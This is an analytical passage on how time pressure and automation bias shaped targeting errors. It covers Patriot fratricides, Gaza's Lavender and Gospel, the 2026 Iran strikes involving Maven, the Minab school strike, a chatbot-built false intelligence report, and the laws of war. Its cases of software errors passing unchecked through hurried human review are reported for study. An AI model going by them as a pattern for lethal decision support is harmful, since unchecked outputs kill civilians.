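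One cause was that the aircraft's transponder failed to answer Patriot's query, although it had seemed to the aircrew to be working (FlightGlobal, 2004). Another was the "wide classification criteria" that Patriot's software used for anti-radiation missiles, as Caplin put it, quoted in The Register (2004). Wide criteria catch more kinds of missile, but also more aircraft that fly like one. The British inquiry also listed the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the Patriot crew's training as factors. American investigators agreed about the transponder but found no negligence, and said that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

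Accounts differ on whether the crew had to approve the launch. Hawley attributes both losses to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues, in their study of automation bias, write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. FlightGlobal says the battery was in "autonomous mode", but this seems to mean that it was cut off from its headquarters, since the article then mentions its communications equipment. A press report reprinted by the AI Incident Database calls the choice a "split-second decision", which is not a measured time, and adds that the crew was inexperienced.

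### The order that destroyed an F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This let people approve each attack, but the safeguard failed during the same war.

Radar interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing several batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. By Hawley's account, he only wanted to prepare, and either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. In that mode, his order in effect approved an attack. The first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

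An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the evidence against the target looked clearer afterwards than it had at the time, and because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

Hawley counts these accidents as two of Patriot's 11 missile engagements in the war, or 18 per cent. The share is high partly because real Iraqi missiles were rare, as real attacks are in nuclear early warning. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights that month, so the two losses amount to about one in every 20,000 flights. The rate must have been higher for aircraft that came within a battery's range.

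### What an operator could base a veto on

An operator on the loop can stop a launch, but she needs a reason to do so. Suppose her screen shows an anti-radiation missile approaching. If she wrongly stops the launch, the missile may kill her and her crew. The computer derived the label from the speed and course shown beside it, so those measurements are not independent evidence. The target does not answer the identification query, which is consistent with a missile but also with an aircraft whose transponder is broken. A headquarters that knew which aircraft were returning could tell the two apart, but the battery that shot down the Tornado reportedly had no direct communications.

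The software made it harder for operators to intervene. Hawley writes that the automatic mode had few "decision leverage points" at which they could influence how the system chose its targets. They could let it run or halt it, but had little ability to adjust it, for example by telling it to treat one doubtful object more cautiously.

Long quiet periods are another difficulty. When Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the war, he described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has seen nothing unusual all day must quickly notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and decide whether to overrule the machine.

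Training did little to prepare crews for that minute. According to Kahn and colleagues, critics found that it relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that ballistic missiles leave very little time. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and blamed a chain of human and machine failures. It found that the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software did not suit the mission. The Army had chosen its settings and drills for speed, so time pressure had begun to affect crews' decisions long before any target appeared.

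The accidents compare as follows:

| | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 3 minutes 40 seconds, mostly spent on gunboats | Very short, with no measured figure in press accounts | Short, with no figure in Hawley's account |
| Machine | Altitude and code correct | Wrong: classified an aircraft as a missile | Wrong: reported a missile that did not exist |
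| Human action | Passed on false reports without checking the readout | Accepted the classification | Made launchers ready without intending to fire |
| Main causes found | Stress, short time, fixed expectations | Wide criteria, failed transponder, rules and training | Radar interference, automatic mode, misunderstood order |

Three accidents cannot show how often haste causes mistakes, because nobody investigates hurried decisions that turn out well. Each accident also had causes besides haste. But they are evidence that hurried people do not always defer to machines. A crew short of time may stick to what it already believes, whether that belief came from a colleague or a computer.

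Neither service's general attitude to automation prevented a disaster. Kahn and colleagues write that the Army encouraged crews to trust Patriot, while the Navy taught Aegis crews that parts of their system might fail and left most decisions to people. Even a crew that has learned to be sceptical of a machine still has to check the information it displays.

### When automatic fire is defensible

Some missiles arrive so fast that defenders who waited for a person's approval to fire would be hit. Suppose an anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship, which must destroy it at least five kilometres away. The missile takes 67 seconds to cover the 20 kilometres between those points. If tracking it takes ten seconds and the interceptor needs eight to reach it, about 49 seconds remain for a decision. That may be enough for one missile, but if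 eight arrive together, an officer has about six seconds for each, and less if any interceptor misses.

Holding fire can also get people killed. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and memory of the attack influenced the captain of the Vincennes. A rule that always favoured waiting would have protected the airliner, but sailors on another ship might die because of it.

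Automatic fire is easiest to justify when few harmless objects resemble the target. A warhead falling from the edge of space resembles almost nothing else, which is why Hawley thought a high level of automation was reasonable for Safeguard. But a fighter and an airliner leaving the same airport may look alike on radar, so a system that fires automatically at aircraft is much more likely to kill the wrong people.

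Officers can also set limits beforehand. They can set Aegis to fire automatically only at objects that meet chosen conditions, and a person can still stop it. Summers likewise describes automated air defence as confined to a narrow range of situations, with parameters that people set in advance. The Phalanx, a short-range gun that protects ships, works similarly, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. On the morning of the shootdown, one of the Vincennes' two short-range guns was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on, and the other was out of order.

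Setting limits on automatic fire in advance moves part of the judgement to a time when nobody is in a hurry. Staff might decide that a battery may fire automatically only at objects faster than 800 metres a second. This would exclude a Tornado, which cannot fly that fast, but would also leave slower missiles for people to deal with. Staff can weigh that trade-off for days, and change the limit if the enemy brings a different missile or friendly aircraft start using a new route. The criteria that led to the Tornado being shot down were also set in advance, so the limits still have to suit the place and the threat.

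A speed limit would probably not have saved the F/A-18, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile. Requiring confirmation from a second radar might have saved it, if the same interference did not affect both radars. The people in charge must also know which action allows the system to fire, and crews need a working link to someone who knows where friendly aircraft are.

### From written rules to learned models

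Aegis and Patriot applied rules that engineers had written. When Patriot mistook a Tornado for a missile, investigators could identify the classification criteria as a cause, and engineers could then narrow them. A machine-learning model has no written criteria to correct. Its developers can retrain it on more examples, but must then test whether the change has created new errors. Recordings like those from the Vincennes would show a learned model's output and what its users did, but not necessarily why the model produced that output.

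The human difficulties carry over more directly, because they do not depend on how a computer reaches its answer. An operator watching a learned model may also see nothing unusual for weeks, lack independent evidence and be blamed for a wrong veto. Hawley thinks the lessons of Patriot apply to newer automation, and that the technology may be easier to fix than the training and organisation around it.

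Officers can set fixed limits on a learned model too, such as a permitted area or a minimum speed. These limits work well for missile defence, where speed and trajectory rule out most harmless objects. They help much less when software proposes targets on the ground, because no simple measurement distinguishes a rocket launcher from a covered farm lorry, or a fighter from a civilian.

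## AI-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran

Reporting on the wars in Gaza and Iran is the best public evidence of how people review ground targets that software has helped to find. The pressure on these reviewers came much more from the number of targets than from deadlines. The evidence is much weaker than for the Vincennes, where investigators could compare the crew's testimony with recorded data. Most of the evidence from Gaza and Iran is what unnamed officers and officials told reporters and how spokespeople replied.

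A force may strike the wrong target in such a campaign for three reasons. The people who reviewed the target may have deferred to the software. Their commanders may have set a pace or a standard of proof that let many wrong targets through, even if the reviewers were careful. Or the data may have been wrong before the software or the reviewers used them. More than one reason can apply to the same strike, but they call for different remedies. For example, teaching analysts to doubt the software does little good if the only photograph they have is many years old.

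### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has used a program called Gospel to propose buildings and other structures as targets. Another program, Lavender, reportedly scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Much of what is publicly known about both programs comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who wrote about Gospel in November 2023 and Lavender in April 2024 for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site.

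Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, gave the best-known figure for the pace of target production. He told an Israeli newspaper that the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, while the software produced 100 in a day during the war of May 2021, and that the military attacked half of them. He was comparing a year of ordinary work with a day of war, when more staff and surveillance would have raised output anyway. Something kept the military from attacking the other half, but it could just as easily have been a shortage of aircraft as careful review.

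The military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. It did not say how many of these Gospel had proposed. According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, the military turned to Gospel for hundreds of new targets after exhausting the list it had prepared before the war.

Abraham's report on Lavender relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They told him that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks. The army approved its general use about two weeks into the war, they said, after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found the software right about 90 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000. A sample of 300 names could by chance be off by three or four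 percentage points, so the number might be from about 2,400 to 5,000. The estimate also depends on how well the staff could tell who was a militant.

### The dispute over 20 seconds

One of the six officers said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person, handled dozens a day and added nothing but a stamp of approval. According to Abraham's sources, the main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women fighters. A reviewer who heard a woman's voice on a recording would reject the target, but this check could not catch the more likely mistake of listing the wrong man. The officers said that those wrongly listed included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people using a militant's old phone.

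The number of names doesn't fully explain why the check was so short. At 20 seconds each, 60 names take 20 minutes, so the officer could have spent longer on each unless other duties filled his shift. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 people would take about 6,200 hours, which 77 analysts could work in two 40-hour weeks. Ten minutes might not have been enough to establish who someone was, but an intelligence service at war could probably have found that many analysts. If reviews were as short as the officer said, either commanders didn't think longer ones were worth the effort or reviewers saw no point in them.

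The Israeli military rejected Abraham's account when it appeared. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Its procedures require a trained analyst to identify a target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it, while lawyers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise the proposals in a "target room".

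The denial mostly describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both could be true about the length of reviews. But the two accounts conflict over what Lavender is. The Washington Post supported the officers on this point, reporting that Lavender gives a percentage score for how likely a person is to be a militant.

The Post also reported that the army required less corroborating evidence for a Lavender score after the war began. Kahn and colleagues cite this article in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets and conclude that the early reporting, which said people had only seconds to decide on a strike, "was likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

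The footnote is weak evidence against the 20-second figure, because Kahn and colleagues say the controversy is beyond the scope of their paper and offer no measurements of how long reviews took. The evidence for the figure is also weak, since a few officers' accounts can't establish what the whole army did. Campaigners have nevertheless treated it as settled. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" verifying and approving a strike, and doesn't mention the dispute.

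Kahn and colleagues may still be right that the threshold for marking someone as a militant mattered more than the seconds spent checking each name. Suppose a strict threshold puts 10,000 people on a list, of whom 500 are not militants. A looser one adds 20,000 people, of whom 5,000 are not militants. If careful reviewers then catch half of all the errors, 2,750 wrong names remain on the longer list. The shorter list would contain only 500 even if nobody reviewed it. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of people Lavender marked depended on where the army set the threshold, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers.

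Commanders also decide how many civilian deaths to accept, and spending more time confirming a target's identity would not change that number. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The military replied that it assesses every strike individually and does not make such judgements by category.

The two claims about Gaza are compatible, because an army can both lower its targeting threshold and review the resulting names in seconds. A commander who has accepted a 10 per cent error rate also has less reason to require long reviews. The claims differ over whether responsibility lies with reviewers who trusted Lavender too much or with commanders whose orders treated its score as sufficient.

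### The bombing of Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the two countries together claimed to have struck 4,000 in four days. Hehir notes that this is more than were struck in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State. She writes that the United States reportedly aims for 1,000 strikes an hour, which looks like a distorted version of the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

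The Arms Control Association reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The Air Force Times reports that the language model Claude ranked targets inside Maven by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Citing the Washington Post, it adds that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. If that figure and the figure of more than 1,000 targets are both right, planners must have prepared many of the targets earlier or in some other way.

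Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies* (2026). Admiral Cooper had given a similar assurance in March. Both assurances concern who makes the final decision, not whether that person checks the target. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

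Neither government has published how long people spent reviewing each target in Iran. The closest available information comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* summarises. In earlier conflicts, staff could take hours to prepare a proposed list of targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of this work in minutes, according to people familiar with an internal Pentagon review.

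That comparison is for a whole list, and nobody has said how long the lists were, so it doesn't give the time per target. If a list of 60 names took half an hour, each would get 30 seconds. Some of the time saved was probably clerical, but the work also included assessing whether each target suited the operation's aims, which takes some judgement. Officers may have spent longer on each target at a later stage.

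According to the occupancy calculation, the number of strikes alone did not force anyone to rush the final check. Most military bases and headquarters also stay where they are, so staff can examine them weeks before a war. The first day's total is therefore weak evidence of how much time the reviewers had, unless the order to prepare so many targets came late. Officials who worked on the Pentagon's inquiry into the bombing of a school say the order did come late.

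### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported for CNN that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

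The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Within two weeks, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that American forces had hit the school by mistake while attacking the base next to it. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause.

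Later reports explain why the data was so old. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which retells the Bloomberg investigation, says that the military's main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although commercial satellite images showed that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by about 2017. Images from the following year showed brightly painted structures and a football field. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system that did not feed the targeting database.

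According to The New York Times, targeting staff used a satellite image that was about seven years old and did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football field. The image may have been older than reported, or staff may have had the decisive evidence in front of them and failed to recognise it.

The error also passed through several organisations. According to TRT World, targeting normally has several layers of verification, and investigators were examining the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite intelligence, as well as Central Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency. If each layer relied on the same database, an officer could correctly confirm that the coordinates matched the listed Revolutionary Guard site and still approve an attack on a school.

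The Pentagon has specialists who map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration had cut the number of these specialists and that none of them reviewed the Minab site. A specialist looking for civilians would have had more reason than a weapons planner to open a recent image. This is the clearest case of a missing check in the published accounts, and it resulted from a staffing decision.

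AI's contribution is less clear. The wrong classification was already in the database, and Maven seems to have passed it on. None of these accounts says that software mistook the school for a military building. But officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. If they took the lack of a warning to mean that the entry was correct, they made an omission error.

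Palantir answered that neither the data in the system nor the task of finding flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Both this reply and the officials' account could be true, since staff can expect a program to do something its maker never promised. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. The person said the function had already found some anomalies but did not say how many.

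Another account suggests that people ignored correct software warnings. Three sources told CNN in July that officials had disregarded repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". According to The New Arab's retelling, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), these alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, though it is unclear whether that platform was part of Maven. If staff saw a correct alert and went ahead, the problem was that they or the people who gave them their orders put speed first, not that they trusted the machine too much.

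The officials whom the Los Angeles Times cites also blame speed in part. In the last days of February, the administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which reduced the time for finalising targets. No enemy action forced the United States to attack then, and the building could not move. A commander might want to strike many bases on the first day, because people and equipment leave once the bombing starts, but planners could still have held back the sites with the oldest data until someone had looked at a new image.

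At ten minutes per target, 21 people could have checked new images of 1,000 targets in one eight-hour day. Some sites would have needed much longer, but an analyst who opened a recent image of Minab would have seen walls between the school and the base, and probably the football field. Sending only the targets with old data to a second analyst would have taken even less time.

The Pentagon has not released its findings, so outsiders cannot check these accounts against the documents. The Los Angeles Times reported on 21 September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. A Pentagon spokesperson said it was still under way. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. The retellings of Bloomberg's investigation closely match the Los Angeles Times article, so they should count as one body of evidence. The finding that the data were old has the best support,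 because several news organisations reported it separately in March. The claims about excessive reliance on Maven and about ignored alerts each rest on a few anonymous sources, some of whom may have wanted to shift the blame.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) first reported that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship that spring over nuclear weapons parts that did not exist. Fuller retellings describe how the analyst used the software and how officials found the mistake. The table follows Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) and adds what someone could have checked at each step.

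| Step | What happened | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, its list of cargo | Reading the manifest entry and asking a specialist about the material |
| Answer | The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and misidentified the material | Comparing the answer with the original intercepts |
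| Report | The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report | A second analyst, or a note saying that software had identified the cargo |
| Circulation | Military officials received it as ordinary intelligence | Asking for the evidence behind the claim |
| Operation | Armed personnel prepared to board, and aircraft took off | A closer reading of the report, which is how officials found the error |

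The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Officers are used to trusting reports in the standard format, because analysts normally write them after weighing the sources. Here the format hid the fact that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion. Only the analyst could have shown automation bias, since the officials who prepared the operation apparently did not know that a machine had been involved.

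The mixture of sources could also have misled readers into treating the public information and the intercepts as independent confirmation, when a single mistake by the chatbot could have produced the whole finding.

Officials took a closer look at the report shortly before the operation was due, but no published account explains why. They could stop more easily than the staff who attacked Minab, because aircraft can turn back and a boarding party can wait. They may also have been more careful because a clash with China would have been serious. It would be unwise to rely on similar scrutiny when a target is one of a thousand.

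All of this comes from four anonymous sources familiar with the incident, who described it to CNN, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that all four said the military moved towards intercepting the ship, but only two described the boarding party and the aircraft in flight. Ynet attributes these details to all four. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the original intelligence came from, answered CNN's questions. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a judgement about what China would have done.

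*Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian summary of the CNN story, also describes pressure on analysts beyond this case. Some long-serving intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, told CNN that the technology had put pressure on analysts to produce and circulate intelligence faster, which could lead to mistakes. Several sources thought young analysts were more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. One said the error in this case was not the only one of its kind since the tools spread through the government. These are impressions rather than measurements, and nobody has said whether the analyst in this case was young or working to a deadline.

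The analyst may also have had no clear rule to follow. Intelligence experts cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* say that parts of the US government use different AI tools under different safety standards, and that no single standard covers how staff verify the output.

### Deciding between the explanations

The three explanations fit the cases to different degrees:

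| | Individuals deferred to the machine | Commanders set the pace or the threshold | The underlying data were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | Some support, from officers who described very short reviews | Best supported, from reports of a movable threshold and weaker rules on corroboration | Little public evidence |
| Minab | Some support, from officials who said that staff expected Maven to catch old data | Good support, from accounts of the late order, the ignored alerts and the staff cuts | Best supported, by several separate reports |
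| Chinese ship | Best supported for the analyst, but not for the officials who received the report | Some support, from general remarks about pressure to work faster | No sign so far, since the chatbot reportedly misread the intelligence |

Minab shows why the second and third explanations are hard to separate. Old data caused the error, but databases always contain some old entries, and staff would look for them when finalising targets. With more time, staff would probably have removed the school from the target list only if they had also been told to obtain new images, so haste was harmful mainly because it meant that step was skipped.

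In the Israeli experiment, personnel trusted a machine less than a human officer, which gives some reason to favour the second explanation for Gaza, but records from the war would be better evidence. If the army's logs showed that reviewers rejected names from Lavender less often than equally well-supported names from human analysts, that would suggest they deferred to the machine. Dated orders would show when commanders changed the threshold or the rules on corroboration. If wrong approvals rose after such an order while reviews took the same time, the threshold was probably the cause. If they rose when reviews became shorter but the threshold stayed the same, lack of time would be the likelier cause. An inquiry would also have to establish which approved targets were militants, and the evidence for that may have been destroyed with their homes.

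For Minab, the most useful record is the history of the database entry, including the date of each image and the name of each office that confirmed the entry. The platform's log would show whether an alert appeared, who saw it and who dismissed it. Messages from superiors could show whether that person had been told to save time. For the ship, investigators would need the analyst's exchange with the chatbot and a log of the documents the analyst opened before sending the report. If the analyst never opened the manifest, they clearly deferred to the machine. If they read it but did not recognise the material, they may have lacked expertise rather than time.

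Armed forces may not keep all of these records. Hehir writes that the Department of War, when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

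## What law and policy require of a hurried decision

The laws of war require attackers to do what is feasible to check a target, but no treaty sets a minimum time for doing so. This leaves open how much checking a commander may skip when time is short, and whether it matters if the commander chose the deadline. Governments have written policies on military AI, but the most detailed ones cover weapons that select their own targets, not software that recommends targets to a person.

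### Three duties that take time

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. These duties continue after the commander has approved the strike on the truck beside the farmhouse.

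There may be only seconds to cancel an attack. In April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in Serbia, and a passenger train reached the bridge while the bomb was in flight. At least ten people died. A committee that reviewed the air campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought the officer guiding the bomb had probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. The crew then launched a second bomb, which also hit the train. The committee's members disagreed about whether the second launch was reckless, but they recommended against a criminal investigation.

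More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Customary law still binds all three. It develops from what states do in the belief that they are legally obliged to. The ICRC considers the duty to take all feasible precautions part of customary law, and reads the customary rules as calling for decisions based on information from all available sources. The United States disputes parts of the ICRC's method for identifying custom, but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions.

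Even when time is short, the Protocol requires attackers who are in doubt to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house or school is not in military use. The Pentagon's law of war manual has included a similar presumption since July 2023. Neither document gives a percentage, so lawyers can disagree about how much doubt is enough. But a reviewer who still has serious doubts when time runs out should reject the target or wait. These rules offer less protection when haste keeps people from noticing reasons for doubt. For example, an analyst who never opens a recent image of a listed military base has no reason to suspect that part of it is now a school.

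### When the shortage of time was chosen

When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Many states use similar wording. If a launcher is about to fire, a commander may have to decide without a second drone flight that would have been feasible an hour earlier. Feasibility is harder to judge if the commander was hurried only because headquarters wanted a certain number of targets by midnight.

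One answer is that an analyst with two minutes must do only what two minutes allow, whoever set the deadline. The definition includes military considerations, such as the chance that a fast attack will achieve surprise or prevent the enemy from dispersing. The Protocol also does not require a particular number of analysts. If commanders had to justify every choice of pace afterwards, courts would be reviewing the conduct of whole campaigns, which they are poorly equipped to do.

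The other answer is that commanders cannot excuse a missing check by citing a shortage of time they created themselves. Amoroso and colleagues, who distinguish induced from inherent shortages of time, apply this view to the reported Israeli practice in Gaza. They accept that producing targets faster is not in itself unlawful, but argue that reviews of about 20 seconds, under superiors who rewarded volume, would breach the duty of precautions. Article 57 gives them some support, because it covers people who plan attacks as well as those who approve them, and setting the pace is part of planning. The committee on the 1999 campaign likewise wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets.

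The two answers conflict less if they apply to different people. An analyst who receives a list an hour before an attack may have done everything that was still feasible, while the general who set the date could have allowed another day. In the case of the Minab school, officials said a late order had shortened the final checks. The general's defence would depend on how much military advantage a delay would have lost. The need for surprise would not easily justify including the few fixed sites with the oldest data, and a wish to report a high number of strikes is not a military advantage.

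Responsibility can still be lost when one organisation relies on another's information. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had mistaken it for a Yugoslav supply agency. The same committee held that neither the aircrew nor the senior leaders should face criminal responsibility, because the aircrew had been told the target was military and another agency had given the leaders the wrong information. A state may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty, and the United States paid China and the victims' families. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, so an honest mistake made in haste will rarely be a war crime.

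Amoroso and colleagues also cite Lavender's reported error rate of 10 per cent. They argue that Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it was not allowed to attack, and therefore breached the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters and on excessive harm. But some error is virtually certain in any long campaign. A method that was 99.9 per cent accurate would still wrongly mark about 37 people in a list of 37,000. A better test is how many errors a feasible check would have removed. If a manageable amount of extra review could have removed half of Lavender's errors, it would be hard to argue that nothing more was feasible.

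Software can also make more checks feasible. A headquarters that needed a day to obtain a new satellite image could sometimes reasonably attack without one. If software can find the image in seconds, the headquarters has little excuse for not looking at it. The law may therefore require more checks from commanders who use software to shorten reviews.

### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge whether expected civilian harm was excessive by asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) describes this commander as trained, competent and acting in good faith in similar conditions, on the information known at the time. She argues that AI decision support makes it harder for commanders to meet this standard. The software turns parts of the question into numbers, such as expected deaths or the probability of civilian harm, and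 delivers them quickly for many targets. Commanders may anchor on these numbers, and those who repeatedly accept the software's answers may lose the ability to make the judgement unaided. When the target list is very long, staff may skip verification entirely.

Dorsey sees a forerunner of this in the *non-combatant casualty cutoff value*, a number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer may approve a strike without going to a higher authority. The United States and some allies used such cutoffs against Islamic State. A cutoff saves time because senior officers review only the strikes with the highest expected civilian deaths, but it does not determine whether a strike is lawful. Suppose the cutoff is five and the software predicts four civilian deaths in a strike on a lorry carrying spare tyres. The strike needs no higher approval, but four deaths could well be excessive for a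 load of tyres. A hurried officer may take the low number to mean that the strike is also lawful.

Some of Dorsey's claims go beyond the evidence. To support her claim that staff skip verification, she cites an article she wrote with the lawyer Marta Bo, but the experiments on military users do not show that they generally defer to machines. She also writes that data processing leaves no room for uncertainty, although many of these systems report probabilities. Her central point does not depend on either claim, because even a perfectly accurate estimate of four deaths cannot show whether four is too many.

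Defenders of a hurried commander can reply that the law does not punish people for mistakes about facts they could not have known. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose troops had burned towns across northern Norway to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges acquitted him of that charge because the situation, as it appeared to him, could have led him to honestly believe the destruction was urgently necessary. By the same reasoning, a commander who has ten minutes to decide and relies on a well-tested system may act reasonably even if the system turns out to be wrong.

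But information can be available to a commander who has not looked at it. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected when "making reasonable use of the information available". Available information includes a video that an officer could have opened with one click and a test report showing that the software confuses lorries with launchers. The reply to Dorsey therefore works well for a commander who checked and was deceived, but badly for one who had time to check and did not.

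The standard also compares a commander with others working in similar conditions. If every headquarters in an army reviews targets in a minute, a commander who does the same may look reasonable. A court could avoid this problem only by also asking whether a reasonable commander would have accepted that pace.

The law is even less settled for a government that reacts to a false alarm. Amoroso and colleagues note that lawyers still debate whether a state may rely on self-defence if it honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack. That debate has mostly concerned cyberattacks, where the victim may have days to investigate, whereas a government has only minutes after a nuclear warning.

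### American policy and voluntary commitments

Under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, any fully or partly autonomous weapon must leave the people who command and operate it "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force. American officials have said that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive is more lenient when the enemy causes the time pressure. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people.

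The directive applies only to weapon systems, such as a missile that finds its own target. Planning software such as Maven does not fire weapons, so the directive does not govern how long a Maven user spends on a recommendation. The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 does cover such software, but it requires no reports on how users check recommendations, although it requires them on speed.

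The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though it is not legally binding. It covers decision support systems as well as weapons, and it calls for training so that personnel understand a system's limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. Training is only a partial remedy for haste, because it does not give a hurried analyst more time.

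The ICRC addresses time more directly, recommending that armed forces design and use decision support systems so that people keep "sufficient time and space" for deliberation. It suggests that the systems may need to inform decisions at human speed, and that users should be able to challenge and disregard an output. The ICRC does not specify how many minutes are sufficient. No single figure would suit both a missile attack and a strike on a fixed building, but without one, a force can claim that it left sufficient time, and that claim is hard to disprove.

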